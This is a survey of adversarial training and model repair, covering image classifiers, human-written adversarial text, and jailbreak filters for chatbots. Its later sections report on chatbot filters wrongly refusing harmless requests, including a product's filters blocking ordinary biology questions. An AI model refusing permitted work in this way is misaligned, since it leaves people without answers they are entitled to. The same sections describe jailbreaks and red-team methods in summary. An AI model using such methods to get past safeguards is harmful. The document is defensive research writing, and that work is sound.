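When each pixel could change by at most 0.3 of the range from black to white, the limit Mądry and colleagues used to train their digit classifier, 21 of 100 alterations succeeded. With a limit of 0.4, 37 succeeded. One of the researchers also edited 50 images by hand within the 0.4 limit, and 88% of the edits changed the label. When the program could change a few pixels by any amount, it succeeded on 55 of 100 images, typically by changing 25 of the 784 pixels.

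Robust networks matched people's new labels less often than ordinary networks did. On the relabelled images with a limit of 0.3, an ordinary network gave the new label 33% of the time, and Mądry and colleagues' network never did. A proof guaranteed that another network would keep the original label on at least 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4. That network gave the original label to 96% of the 100 altered images, but it matched people's labels on only 63% of them, and on only 12% of the hand-edited ones. The proof is mathematically correct, but keeping the original label is the wrong requirement when a change alters the label people give.

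Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal excess invariance, because the standard digit collection is so tidy. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in that collection, even after changes of 0.4 per pixel, but it is presumably a poor sign of an 8 in general.

These experiments show that wrongly labelled images exist within the limits used for training, but not how often training produces them, because Tramèr and colleagues designed their alterations to change the class, while PGD alters images only to raise the loss.

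### Labels on generated test images

In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) measured how often automatic test generators keep the right label. They ran five generators on handwritten digits, photographs of house numbers and general photographs. Every search started from images of a 5 or a pizza and stopped when the network's answer changed. Each generator produced 100 images for each digit task and 20 for the general photograph task, and two people recruited online classified each image. An image counted as valid if both recognised any of the task's categories in it.

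On average, 96% of the handwritten digits and 81% of the house numbers were valid. The table shows the percentage of valid images that kept their original label.

| Generator | What it alters | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | lighting and patches of pixels | 92 | 79 | 94 |
| DLFuzz | pixels, by adding faint noise | 99 | 50 | 95 |
| Sinvad | the numbers from which a generative network draws the image | 58 | 9 | 83 |
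| Feature Perturbations | values inside a generative network | 54 | 46 | 100 |
| DeepJanus | the curves that trace a digit | 93 | 9 | not run |

In one case, Sinvad changed a house-number image of a 5 into what people read as a 1. If the network also classifies the new image as a 1, it is right, but the generator reports a failure, and retraining with the inherited label, 5, would train the network to label this 1 as a 5. The search makes such cases more likely because it looks for images that the network classifies differently from the inherited label, and changing the digit is an easy way to produce one.

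The original photographs are small and often blurred, which may explain some of the trouble. The two people disagreed on about a quarter to a third of the altered house numbers, and Riccio and Tonella left those images out. The results for general photographs are based on very few images, including only six valid ones for Sinvad. Riccio and Tonella adapted DeepXplore to test a single network, so its figures apply to inherited labels rather than majority answers.

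Automatic validity checks don't solve the problem of wrong labels. The two that Riccio and Tonella tried matched human judgments of whether an image was valid 78% of the time, but neither checks which class the image shows. Both accepted all the house-number images that Sinvad generated.

### Images that people also get wrong

For the attacks that most papers use, the best evidence comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained a CIFAR10 classifier that was 93.68% accurate on clean images and 73.71% accurate against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The attacks could change each pixel by up to the limit that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR10. Three team members and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, then classified the 2,629 altered images that the network got wrong.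 The three people also classified the originals.

Human raters' average accuracy was 64% on the altered images, 25% lower than on the originals. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 altered images were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the raters chose the same wrong class. The other invalid images did not clearly show anything.

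If people labeled all the other 7,371 altered images correctly, their accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%. A network that labeled these images as people do would therefore score about 90%, and it could score higher only by giving labels that people reject. Bartoldson and colleagues also extrapolated from training runs of many sizes and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited computation. When they removed the invalid images from the test, their network's score rose to 79.49% and the estimate for people rose to 96.46%.

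The 90% ceiling is a rough estimate. Only three people took part, all from the research team, and they may have misclassified some of the other 7,371 images, which would lower the ceiling. They also misclassified more than a tenth of the originals they saw, so a third or more of the gap between 90% and 100% comes from photographs that are hard to recognise even without an attack. AutoAttack would also produce different images for a different network.

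More importantly for repair, people didn't support the labels on over a quarter of the network's apparent failures. This share may grow as a repair succeeds. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which attacks computed against robust networks fooled people more easily than attacks computed against ordinary ones. Their own preliminary results indicate that attacks during training can produce invalid images too.

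### How bad labels harm retraining

In the later stages of adversarial training, robust accuracy on the training images often keeps rising while robust accuracy on test images peaks and then falls, which is called robust overfitting. In *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) trained a CIFAR10 network whose robust accuracy on test images peaked at 47.35% and ended at 41.42%, while its clean accuracy rose from 82.67% to 84.91% over the same period. They attribute the fall in robust accuracy to the labels that adversarial images inherit from the clean images they were made from.

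Their argument also covers images that have become ambiguous without changing class. Suppose that everyone would call a photograph a cat, but after the attack only 90% would call it a cat and 10% a dog. The inherited label is still a certain "cat". If every training image loses this much clarity, the effect is like having 10% of the labels wrong. Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on the share $p_e$ of wrong labels:

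$$p_e \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{c}{G} \;-\; \frac{\epsilon^2}{4}\,C \;-\; \text{sampling error}.$$

Here $q$ is the average probability that the assigned label is right for an unaltered image, $G$ is an upper limit on how fast that probability changes with the image, and $c$ and $C$ are the smallest and largest values of its curvature. For small attacks the first term dominates, so the bound rises with the size of the attack and the ambiguity of the original images. This version assumes that the attacker knows the true probabilities. A second version, for attacks on a trained network, subtracts further error terms.

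The linear classifier worked by hand earlier shows how such labels do harm. An attack can move an example from either class to $(0.1, 0)$, so that point can receive opposite labels. The best prediction there is a probability of one half for each class. In real images the two altered copies are never quite identical, so a large network can fit both labels by memorising incidental details that tell them apart. Those details don't recur in test images, and they give an attacker more to exploit. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) reports the same effect in a simple digit task with some labels assigned at random. As the share of random labels grew, the error under attack rose sharply, while the ordinary error rose much more slowly.

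Dong and colleagues tested their explanation by separating the labels from the rest of adversarial training. They altered 5,000 images once, using an attack on a robust network, and then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way with the inherited labels. The new network still overfitted when the attack was large. Training on images with random noise did not cause overfitting, even though the noise was strong enough to reduce test accuracy by a similar amount. There was also no overfitting when the attack was small, or when the training images were ones that a group of networks classified confidently.

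Images of that last kind are also easy, so the result could equally mean that the difficulty of the images matters more than their labels. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) give evidence for this in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They ranked the CIFAR10 training images by how often a network got them wrong during training. Robust accuracy on test images began to fall just as the network started to fit the 10,000 hardest training images, while its accuracy on the 10,000 easiest didn't change. Leaving out the hard images improved robustness.

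Attacks widen the gap between how much hard and easy images influence training. For a classifier that gives the right class a score $s$ and the probability $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, an example's influence on the parameters is proportional to $1 - \sigma(s)$. An attack that lowers $s$ by 0.4 raises this factor from 0.38 to 0.48 for a hard example with a score of 0.5, but only from 0.05 to 0.07 for an easy one with a score of 3.

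Hard images can have correct labels. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trained 60 networks of each of several designs, using six training methods, and looked for training images that all 60 got wrong at their most robust point. They found 8,979 such images for MobileNet-V2, a small design, and 1,559 for a much larger one. Wrong labels alone can hardly explain such a large difference. Many of the inherited labels that harm a small network are probably correct, but the network can't detect the features that justify them, so it memorises noise instead. This narrows Dong and colleagues' account but doesn't refute it, because in both accounts the damage comes from training the network to give a confident answer that it can reach only by memorising.

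### Softened labels

A softened label spreads some probability over other classes. Dong and colleagues start with a network that has already gone through adversarial training and mix its answer on the altered image $x'$ with the inherited label $y$:

$$\tilde y = \lambda\, p(x';T) + (1-\lambda)\,y, \qquad p(x';T)_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}.$$

Here $z_j$ is the network's score for class $j$. A temperature $T$ above 1 makes the network's probabilities more even, and $\lambda$ is their weight in the mixture. The method uses the values of $T$ and $\lambda$ for which the mixture best predicts the labels of held-out attacked images. On CIFAR10, these were $T = 1.47$ and $\lambda = 0.8$.

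Suppose the scores for cat, dog and deer are 2, 1 and 0, and the original image was a cat. The ordinary probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the temperature changes them to 0.57, 0.29 and 0.15. Mixing in the inherited label gives 0.65, 0.23 and 0.12. The new network trains towards these three numbers instead of 1, 0 and 0.

The table gives robust accuracy in per cent against AutoAttack, at its peak and at the end of training.

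| Labels | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited | 47.35, then 41.42 | 24.79, then 19.75 | 17.20, then 15.40 |
| Softened, fixed $T = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.5$ | 48.76, then 46.33 | 25.77, then 23.58 | 17.86, then 17.18 |
| Softened, automatic $T$ and $\lambda$ | 49.05, then 48.80 | 26.36, then 26.24 | 18.29, then 18.39 |

Softened labels add 7.4 points at the end of training on CIFAR10. Stopping at the peak with inherited labels recovers 5.9 of those points, and softened labels add only 1.7 points when the two are compared at their peaks. The held-out images also keep their inherited labels, so the choice of $T$ and $\lambda$ still depends on those labels. The method can correct general overconfidence, but it can't reliably identify which images no longer match their inherited labels.

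Later methods vary the amount of softening. Lee and colleagues (the 2026 study of hard images) soften each label in proportion to the image's difficulty, and report that the network can then benefit from hard images without being harmed by them. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) softens labels by different amounts for each class, to make robust accuracy more even across classes. According to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), softening both raises the peak and reduces the later fall, but there is still no agreed theory of why it works.

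### Labels from a second network

The network that supplies the softened labels, called the teacher, can differ from the one being trained, called the student. Researchers disagree about what makes a good teacher. Some methods use an ordinary network, which is more accurate on clean images, and others use a larger robust one. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (Zhou and Pei, 2025) compares the two kinds of teacher for two sizes of student. Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy and then accuracy against PGD, in per cent.

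| Source of labels | Large student | Small student |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | 86.84, 56.83 | 83.92, 51.71 |
| Ordinary network trained alongside (LBGAT) | 88.70, 59.64 | 77.85, 45.80 |
| Ordinary network, softened (LTD) | 84.42, 58.80 | 80.85, 50.80 |
| Larger robust network (ARD) | 88.84, 58.22 | 80.11, 48.60 |
| Larger robust network (IAD) | 87.65, 60.65 | 79.82, 49.71 |
| Larger robust network (RSLAD) | 87.91, 60.46 | 86.93, 46.00 |

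Every teacher improved the large student's robust accuracy, by 1.4 to 3.8 points, but reduced the small student's, by 0.9 to 5.9 points. This is surprising because ARD, IAD and RSLAD are designed to pass robustness on to smaller networks. Zhou and Pei attribute the reduction to teachers giving correct guidance that is too hard for the student to follow.

Lee and Chung work out how this happens in a simplified two-class model. If the teacher gives an image's true class the probability $p$ and the student's score for that class is $s$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $s$ is $\sigma(s) - p$. A student that can't detect the relevant feature starts with a score near zero, so $\sigma(s)$ is about one half. If the teacher is uncertain, $p$ is also about one half, so the gradient is near zero and the student learns almost nothing from the image. If the teacher is confident, $p$ is close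 to 1, the gradient is about $-\tfrac12$, and training keeps raising the score. The student can raise it only by memorising the random noise in that particular image. Lee and Chung prove that in this model the memorised noise eventually overwhelms what the student has learned from other images. They recommend choosing a teacher by how uncertain it is on the images the student can't learn, since a teacher's robust accuracy is a poor guide.

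A second network can also show where the student should stop resisting. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, found that adversarial training moves the boundary between classes further than it needs to in some directions, which lowers clean accuracy. Their helper-based adversarial training adds an example at twice the attack's distance, $x + 2\delta$. Its label is the answer that an ordinary network $F$ gives at $x + \delta$, which is usually the wrong class. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) gives the loss for one image as

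$$L\bigl(f_\theta(x), y\bigr) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\bigr) + \gamma\,L\bigl(f_\theta(x+2\delta),\, F(x+\delta)\bigr).$$

The first term rewards the right answer on the original image. The second penalises any difference between the student's probabilities on the original and altered images (KL is a standard measure of that difference), and the third applies to the helper. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ balance the terms. In the hand-worked example, the attack moved $(0.3, 0.1)$ to $(0, -0.2)$, which the old classifier put in class $-1$. Doubling that alteration gives the helper, $(-0.3, -0.5)$, which is labelled $-1$. The student must still resist the original attack, but must change its answer by the time the alteration is twice as large.

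Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli report that the method notably improves clean accuracy with no loss of robustness. *HALO* (2025) also says it gives a better balance than TRADES, an earlier method that uses only the first two terms, at similar robust accuracy. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli call the helpers wrongly labelled, and the method does not check whether people would agree with the labels. Its success suggests that a label can be useful in training because of where it places the boundary, even if it describes the image wrongly.

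### Smaller changes for some images

The training program can limit the alteration so that the inherited label stays correct, instead of changing the label. In the linear example, any limit below 0.2 prevents attacks on the two classes from reaching the same point. Ideally each image would have its own limit just below $\epsilon^*(x)$, but finding that value requires knowing how large an alteration would make people label the image differently.

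Practical methods use another network in place of people. *Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2021) trains an auxiliary network that produces a mask for the alteration found by PGD, and updates the two networks in turn. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) accounts for the characteristics of each example and uses a teacher to keep the boundary from moving too far. It reports a better balance of clean and robust accuracy than existing defences. Both methods are weak because they rely on networks to recognise when an image is about to change class, and networks that did this reliably would need little repair.

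As a simpler safeguard, Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the digits slightly before each attack during training. The resulting networks matched people's labels more often on the altered digits, but those trained against large changes still did worse than an ordinary network. Checking the labels before retraining, as Qi and Wang did with their question pairs, is practical for a fixed batch of failures but not for min-max training.

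## Text classifiers and language models repaired with labels from people

An image usually keeps its class when every pixel changes slightly. Text has no equivalent, because replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a passage and decides whether a further sentence is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. In the passage, a man called Greg fills in a survey and gives all the information he feels comfortable sharing. The model has to judge the sentence "He gave some of the information he felt comfortable sharing."

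The model labeled the sentence correct. Its writer and both people who checked it labeled it incorrect, because in ordinary speech "some" suggests "not all". If the sentence had said "all" instead of "some", the right label would have been "correct". A logician might agree with the model, since anyone who gives all of something also gives some of it. People have to supply the label because it depends on how people read the sentence.

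### Writing, checking and retraining

Nie and colleagues hired online workers both to write the failures and to check them. Each round had four steps:

1. A writer receives a passage and a target label, and writes a sentence that fits the label but that the current model might get wrong.
2. The writer sees the model's answer. If the model was right, the writer tries again, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 times in later ones.
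3. Two other people check each sentence that the model got wrong, and a third breaks ties. The checkers can overrule the writer's label. If no label wins agreement, the researchers discard the sentence.
4. The researchers train a new model on the old data and the new sentences, including those that the old model got right, and start again with new passages.

The researchers ran three rounds. The first used BERT and the others used RoBERTa, a stronger model of the same type. Both models learn from large amounts of general text before they are trained for a particular task. The passages in the first two rounds came from Wikipedia, and the third round added news, fiction and other sources.

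| Round | Model wrong, by the writer's label | Model wrong, confirmed by checkers | Average tries | Average time per confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 3.4 | 199 s |
| 2 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 6.4 | 355 s |
| 3 | 17.5% | 8.6% | 6.4 | 284 s |
| 3, Wikipedia only | 14.8% | 6.9% | 7.4 | 337 s |

Failures became rarer and took longer to find, though some of the drop in failures after the first round must come from the switch to RoBERTa. In the last two rounds, checkers confirmed only about half of the apparent errors, and training on confirmed errors worked much better than training on the same number of unchecked ones.

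Retraining raised RoBERTa's accuracy on held-out failures from 54.0% to 73.8% for the first round, from 24.2% to 48.9% for the second and from 22.4% to 44.4% for the third. Guessing would score 33%. Accuracy on two standard test sets barely changed, going from 92.7% to 92.6% on one and from 90.6% to 91.0% on the other.

The gains on failures look less impressive beside a control experiment. Nie and colleagues trained and tested RoBERTa on the sentences without the passages, and it scored 46.3% on failures from the second round and 42.8% on those from the third, almost as much as the model given the passages. They conclude that the test sets are very hard, and they rule out poor training data because a model trained only on the new examples reached about 86% on one standard test set. Even so, much of the improvement in the later rounds could come from learning how writers tend to phrase sentences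 of each type.

### Whether the gains carry over

A model can improve on sentences written to fool it without improving on anything else. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* by randomly assigning 741 writers to three groups. All wrote questions about the same 10,000 short Wikipedia passages and highlighted the answers. One group earned a bonus for each question that BERT got wrong, another for each that the model ELECTRA got wrong, and the third wrote questions with no model involved.

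For the BERT comparison, they built three training sets of 11,300 questions, with the same number of questions on each passage. One contained only questions that BERT had answered wrong, another a random sample of all the questions written in an attempt to fool BERT, and the third ordinary questions. The table shows the percentage of questions that RoBERTa answered exactly right after training on each set.

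| Test questions | Trained on BERT's failures | Trained on any questions written against BERT | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier set written to fool RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| DROP, also written to fool a model | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| SQuAD (Wikipedia) | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| NewsQA (news) | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 35.6 | 40.4 | 41.3 |

Training on adversarial questions improved results on other adversarial questions but usually worsened them on other kinds of questions. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT on ordinary questions, it did significantly better than when trained on adversarial ones on 9 of 12 outside test sets, by more than 10 points on 6 of them.

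Keeping only the failures also tended to do worse than keeping a random sample of the same writers' questions. In Qi and Wang's experiment with photographs, selecting failures had brought little benefit on unselected questions. Here the selection did harm, probably because it distorted the mix of questions. Of about 1,130 held-out ordinary questions, 148 began with "when" and 220 with "who", compared with 50 and 159 among the same number of questions that BERT got wrong. BERT was probably good at dates and names, so writers who wanted the bonus had little reason to ask about them.

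A repair would normally keep the original training data, which reduces the damage. RoBERTa scored 73.5% on the original test questions when trained on the original data alone, 72.6% with the failures added, and 73.0% with ordinary questions added instead. But on SearchQA, a set of quiz questions, its score fell from 39.7% to 28.2% with the failures added, and only to 36.0% with ordinary questions added.

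Kaushik and colleagues collected data in a single round. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), Wallace, Williams and colleagues suspected that the benefits require many rounds, because writers must find new kinds of failure whenever retraining removes the old ones. They ran 20 rounds of about a day each. To make this affordable, they used only ten passages and collected 550 sentences per round for a two-label version of the inference task. One group of writers worked against a model that the researchers retrained after every round, another against a model that never changed, and a third without a model.

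The test set contained about 1,000 sentences that researchers had written about the same ten passages without trying to fool any model. Ordinary sentences gave the best accuracy in the first few rounds but soon stopped helping. After 20 rounds, the model trained on sentences written against the regularly updated model made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary sentences. It reached 84.4% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for people. Training on sentences written against the unchanging model gave a result between those of the other two training sets. Sentences written against the updated model also worked best for training a different model, ALBERT, although by a smaller margin.

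Twenty rounds and roughly 700 training sentences per passage repaired the models well on the ten passages but did not measurably improve the general skill. On two outside test sets, all the retrained models performed about as well as the model Wallace and colleagues had started with.

### A filter for injuries

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, set a stricter goal than higher average accuracy. A language model adds one sentence to a piece of fan fiction, and a classifier must reject the sentence if it introduces an injury. The written definition of injury covered anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, including illness and death. More than 100 people supplied labels, and the training treated "unsure" labels as injuries.

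Ziegler and colleagues trained a first classifier on 166,210 labelled texts and then repaired it in three rounds. They added 1,492 texts that people had written to get past it, 12,514 paraphrases of such texts that the language model GPT-3 had generated, and 4,904 rewrites that people had made with a software tool. Each time, they removed an equal number of ordinary texts, so that any improvement would come from the kind of data rather than the amount.

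The researchers instructed GPT-3 to preserve any injury when paraphrasing, and kept only the paraphrases that the classifier rated safe. People found an injury in just 21% of these, so automatically labelling them all as injurious would have been wrong about four times in five. Some of the original texts may have contained no clear injury, but the selection also favoured paraphrases that had lost theirs, just as the searches for misclassified digits favoured images that had turned into another digit.

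After the repair, people needed about twice as long to find a failure:

| | First classifier | Repaired classifier |
|---|---|---|
| With the software tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The figures without the tool are less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 67 minutes for the repaired classifier. The earlier classifiers also missed most of the examples that the repaired classifier missed, so these failures were old weaknesses rather than regressions.

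Performance on ordinary texts stayed about the same after adversarial training. On 100,033 such texts, each classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries, and the share of harmless texts wrongly rejected fell from 25.5% to 24.5%. Readers rated the filtered stories about as highly as unfiltered ones.

Two misses are too few to tell whether the repair made the classifier safer on ordinary text. Four months later, in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Ziegler, who posts as dmz (2022), concluded that the project had fallen well short of its aim. The repair had not reduced the failure rate on randomly chosen text or removed the worst failures. A colleague needed about 40 minutes to produce a text in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly, to which the classifier assigned a 0.10% probability of injury.

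Ziegler suspects that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the rewritten texts. The classifiers were also too small to learn much from about 6,000 such examples. He recommends retraining far more often during data collection, so that the classifier catches texts with a recognisable style and writers have to produce failures that look like ordinary text.

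### What human judgement costs

Human labels are useful because people can judge meaning directly, and for many tasks nothing else can. Ziegler and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to replace their writers with a language model. If the model could identify texts containing injuries better than the classifier could, it would itself be a better classifier. They instead rewarded the model for texts on which two classifiers disagreed. Often the text was harmless and one classifier had wrongly flagged it, which didn't help find missed injuries.

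Human labels are expensive. Kaushik and colleagues spent about $50,000 over seven months, including trial runs. Wallace and colleagues estimate that a sentence written to fool a model costs about twice as much as an ordinary one. They still consider it better value, because ordinary sentences soon stop improving the model. As the repair succeeds, people take longer to find each failure, and the wages paid per failure rise in proportion.

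Adversarial texts cause more disagreement between labellers in some tasks than in others. Two people labelling the injury texts disagreed on 0.39% of ordinary ones and 10.2% of adversarial ones. The writers were told to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they tended towards borderline cases, such as a vague remark implying that someone had cut a throat the day before. Wallace and colleagues discarded 37% of the sentences written against their updated model because labellers disagreed or the quality was poor, but they also discarded 30% of the ordinary ones. In Adversarial NLI, checkers agreed with the writer 84% to 86% of the time, about the same as for two ordinary collections. Discarding disputed texts makes the labels more reliable, but it leaves the model with fewer examples of the cases that are hardest to judge.

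The most serious objection to repairing a model with human-written failures is that they cover too narrow a range, which more money or checking won't necessarily fix. Ziegler reports that many of the hired writers found a few simple tricks and used them repeatedly. The researchers found much more blatant failures with the same tool, partly because they searched differently. The repair therefore depends on who writes the failures and what earns them a bonus.

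### Chatbots and their filters

Chatbot developers need to repair failures quickly, often before people can label thousands of examples. Many failures are jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer a harmful request it would refuse if asked plainly. A developer can retrain the chatbot or a separate classifier that screens its conversations.

*Rapid Response* (2024) tested how much a filter can learn from a few new failures. Retraining the filter on one example of each type of jailbreak cut the success rate of those types more than 15-fold. Fixed text patterns did about as well on the types they were built from but worse on new variants. The retrained filter generalised best, with only a slight increase in refusals of harmless requests.

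More recent filters get most of their labels from people indirectly. People write rules about what the filter should allow, which Anthropic calls a constitution, and developers create training examples from those rules. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that filters trained this way also resisted types of attack absent from their training examples, and that they increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares four versions and finds that the one built for everyday use was the hardest to get past and needed the least compute.

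Retraining a chatbot can again use inherited labels, with an altered request taking its label from the original. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) starts with harmful requests that a model refuses when they are stated plainly but answers when they are disguised. It then trains the model to respond to each disguised request with its own refusal of the plain version. This gave 830 to 1,330 training examples per model without anyone having to label them individually. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) uses the same idea with only 100 harmful requests.

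A disguised request can reasonably inherit the original request's label because the disguise changes the wording but not the harmful intent. As with images, this fails if the change goes too far, in this case by turning a harmful request into a harmless one that the model should answer.

### Harmless requests refused

A model that refused every request would stop every jailbreak, so a repair also has to be judged by how often the model refuses harmless requests. The injury classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless texts, which hardly mattered because the story generator could generate another sentence. Wrongful refusals matter more in a chatbot because they leave the person's question unanswered.

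Wrongful refusals concentrate in conversations near a forbidden topic, so an average over all users can make the problem look small. The filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, but most conversations are nowhere near such a topic. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that the harmless requests a model began to refuse after a safety intervention lay closer to the boundary between harmless and harmful than those it still answered. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) found that simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity could easily separate ordinary requests from malicious ones, but did poorly on harmless requests that the model wrongly refused.

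One remedy is to add harmless lookalikes to the training data, paired with helpful answers. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) does this with prompts that resemble jailbreaks but ask for nothing harmful. A model with 8 billion parameters refused these prompts 17.5% of the time. The method samples four answers to each prompt and trains on one that isn't a refusal. It drops the 9% of prompts for which all four answers were refusals, a share that would be only about 0.1% if refusals were spread evenly across prompts. The training data therefore leaves out the harmless requests that the model refuses most consistently, although a person could write answers for them.

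Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shows how often filters in a public product can block harmless questions. At launch in June 2026, its filters blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model, as Constantin (2026) recounts in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. A writer for Understanding AI triggered them with "What is protein?", according to *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. An immunologist set them off with standard cancer terminology, according to ilsoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), which also reports that Anthropic had said the filters would affect fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure is compatible with these reports, since a small share of all sessions can include most of the sessions in one field. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios, in *Anthropic releases new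 models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the filters.

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how Anthropic rewrote its classifier's rules to spell out harmless uses, with advice from outside and internal experts, then produced new training data and retrained the classifier. The number of biology questions diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests and research that could serve harmful ends.

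The company's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports a further 60% drop in wrongly blocked cybersecurity requests, partly because the rules now allow users to search for software vulnerabilities, which was previously forbidden. Some of the drop could therefore have occurred even if the classifier made exactly the same mistakes as before.

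## What the repair costs in ordinary accuracy

Retraining a network on its failures can make it worse on inputs it used to handle well, as when a filter starts blocking harmless questions. The best measurements of this loss of accuracy come from image classifiers, because researchers have tested many of them on the same images with the same attacks.

### Measuring the cost

Clean accuracy and robust accuracy each describe a single network, so a developer who replaces one network with another also needs to measure regressions. Let $N$ be the network before the repair and $N'$ the network after it. On a test set of $n$ images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the share of regressions is

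$$\tfrac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : N(x_i) = y_i \text{ and } N'(x_i) \neq y_i\}.$$

Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen, in *Enhancing Neural Network Robustness via Synthesis of Repair Programs*, look for the repair with the highest weighted sum of clean and robust accuracy. This sum doesn't count regressions separately, because each newly corrected image cancels out a newly misclassified one. Suppose clean accuracy falls by one percentage point, from 950 correct images out of 1,000 to 940. The repair may have broken 10 images and fixed none, or it may have broken 60 and fixed all 50 that the old network got wrong.

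A repair can improve clean accuracy and still cause regressions that matter. In Qi and Wang's repair of a vision-language model, accuracy on unselected question pairs rose by 5 points while accuracy on negations fell by 9.

Robust accuracy can also mislead when reported alone. RobustBench lists an ordinary CIFAR10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. A program that labels every image "cat" would score 10% on both, because CIFAR10 has ten classes of equal size, so it would beat the ordinary network on robust accuracy.

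### The case for an unavoidable trade-off

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) gave an early sign of a trade-off. It compared 18 classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found that the more accurate ones were generally easier to fool. But the classifiers differed in design, so the comparison doesn't show how making a given network more robust affects its accuracy.

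Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, made the argument precise by constructing a task in which no classifier can have both high ordinary accuracy and high accuracy under attack, however much data it learns from. Like the task Tramèr and Boneh used to show that robustness to one kind of attack can conflict with robustness to another, it has one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals the class, $+1$ or $-1$, 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise.

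Suppose each input has one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones. Each weak feature has standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0.03 in class $+1$ or $-0.03$ in class $-1$. The sign of the weak features' average predicts the right class about 99.9% of the time on clean inputs, but only about 0.1% of the time after an attacker moves every weak feature by 0.06 toward the wrong class. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time on both clean and attacked inputs.

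Combining the two kinds of feature doesn't solve the problem. Consider inputs whose strong feature is $-1$ while their weak features point to $+1$. Clean inputs of this sort come almost entirely from class $+1$, and they are the 5% of that class on which the strong feature is wrong. But an attacker can turn 95% of class $-1$ into inputs that look exactly the same. The classifier can't tell them apart, so an answer that is right for one group is wrong for the other. To reach 99% clean accuracy, it must be right on at least four fifths of the clean ones, which leaves at most a fifth of the attacked ones. A fifth of 95% is 19%, and that is the highest robust accuracy it can have. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability $p$, a classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most

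$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p = 0.95$, a classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues also prove that, for one standard type of linear classifier and slightly more informative weak features, ordinary training gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives 95% on both. The robust classifier therefore loses at least 4 points of clean accuracy, and more data wouldn't recover them.

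### TRADES and its weight

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error into two parts. A network can fail on an attacked image because it was already wrong about the original. Or it can be right about the original while a permitted change is enough to push the image across the boundary between classes. Writing $\mathcal{R}$ for an error rate,

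$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}.$$

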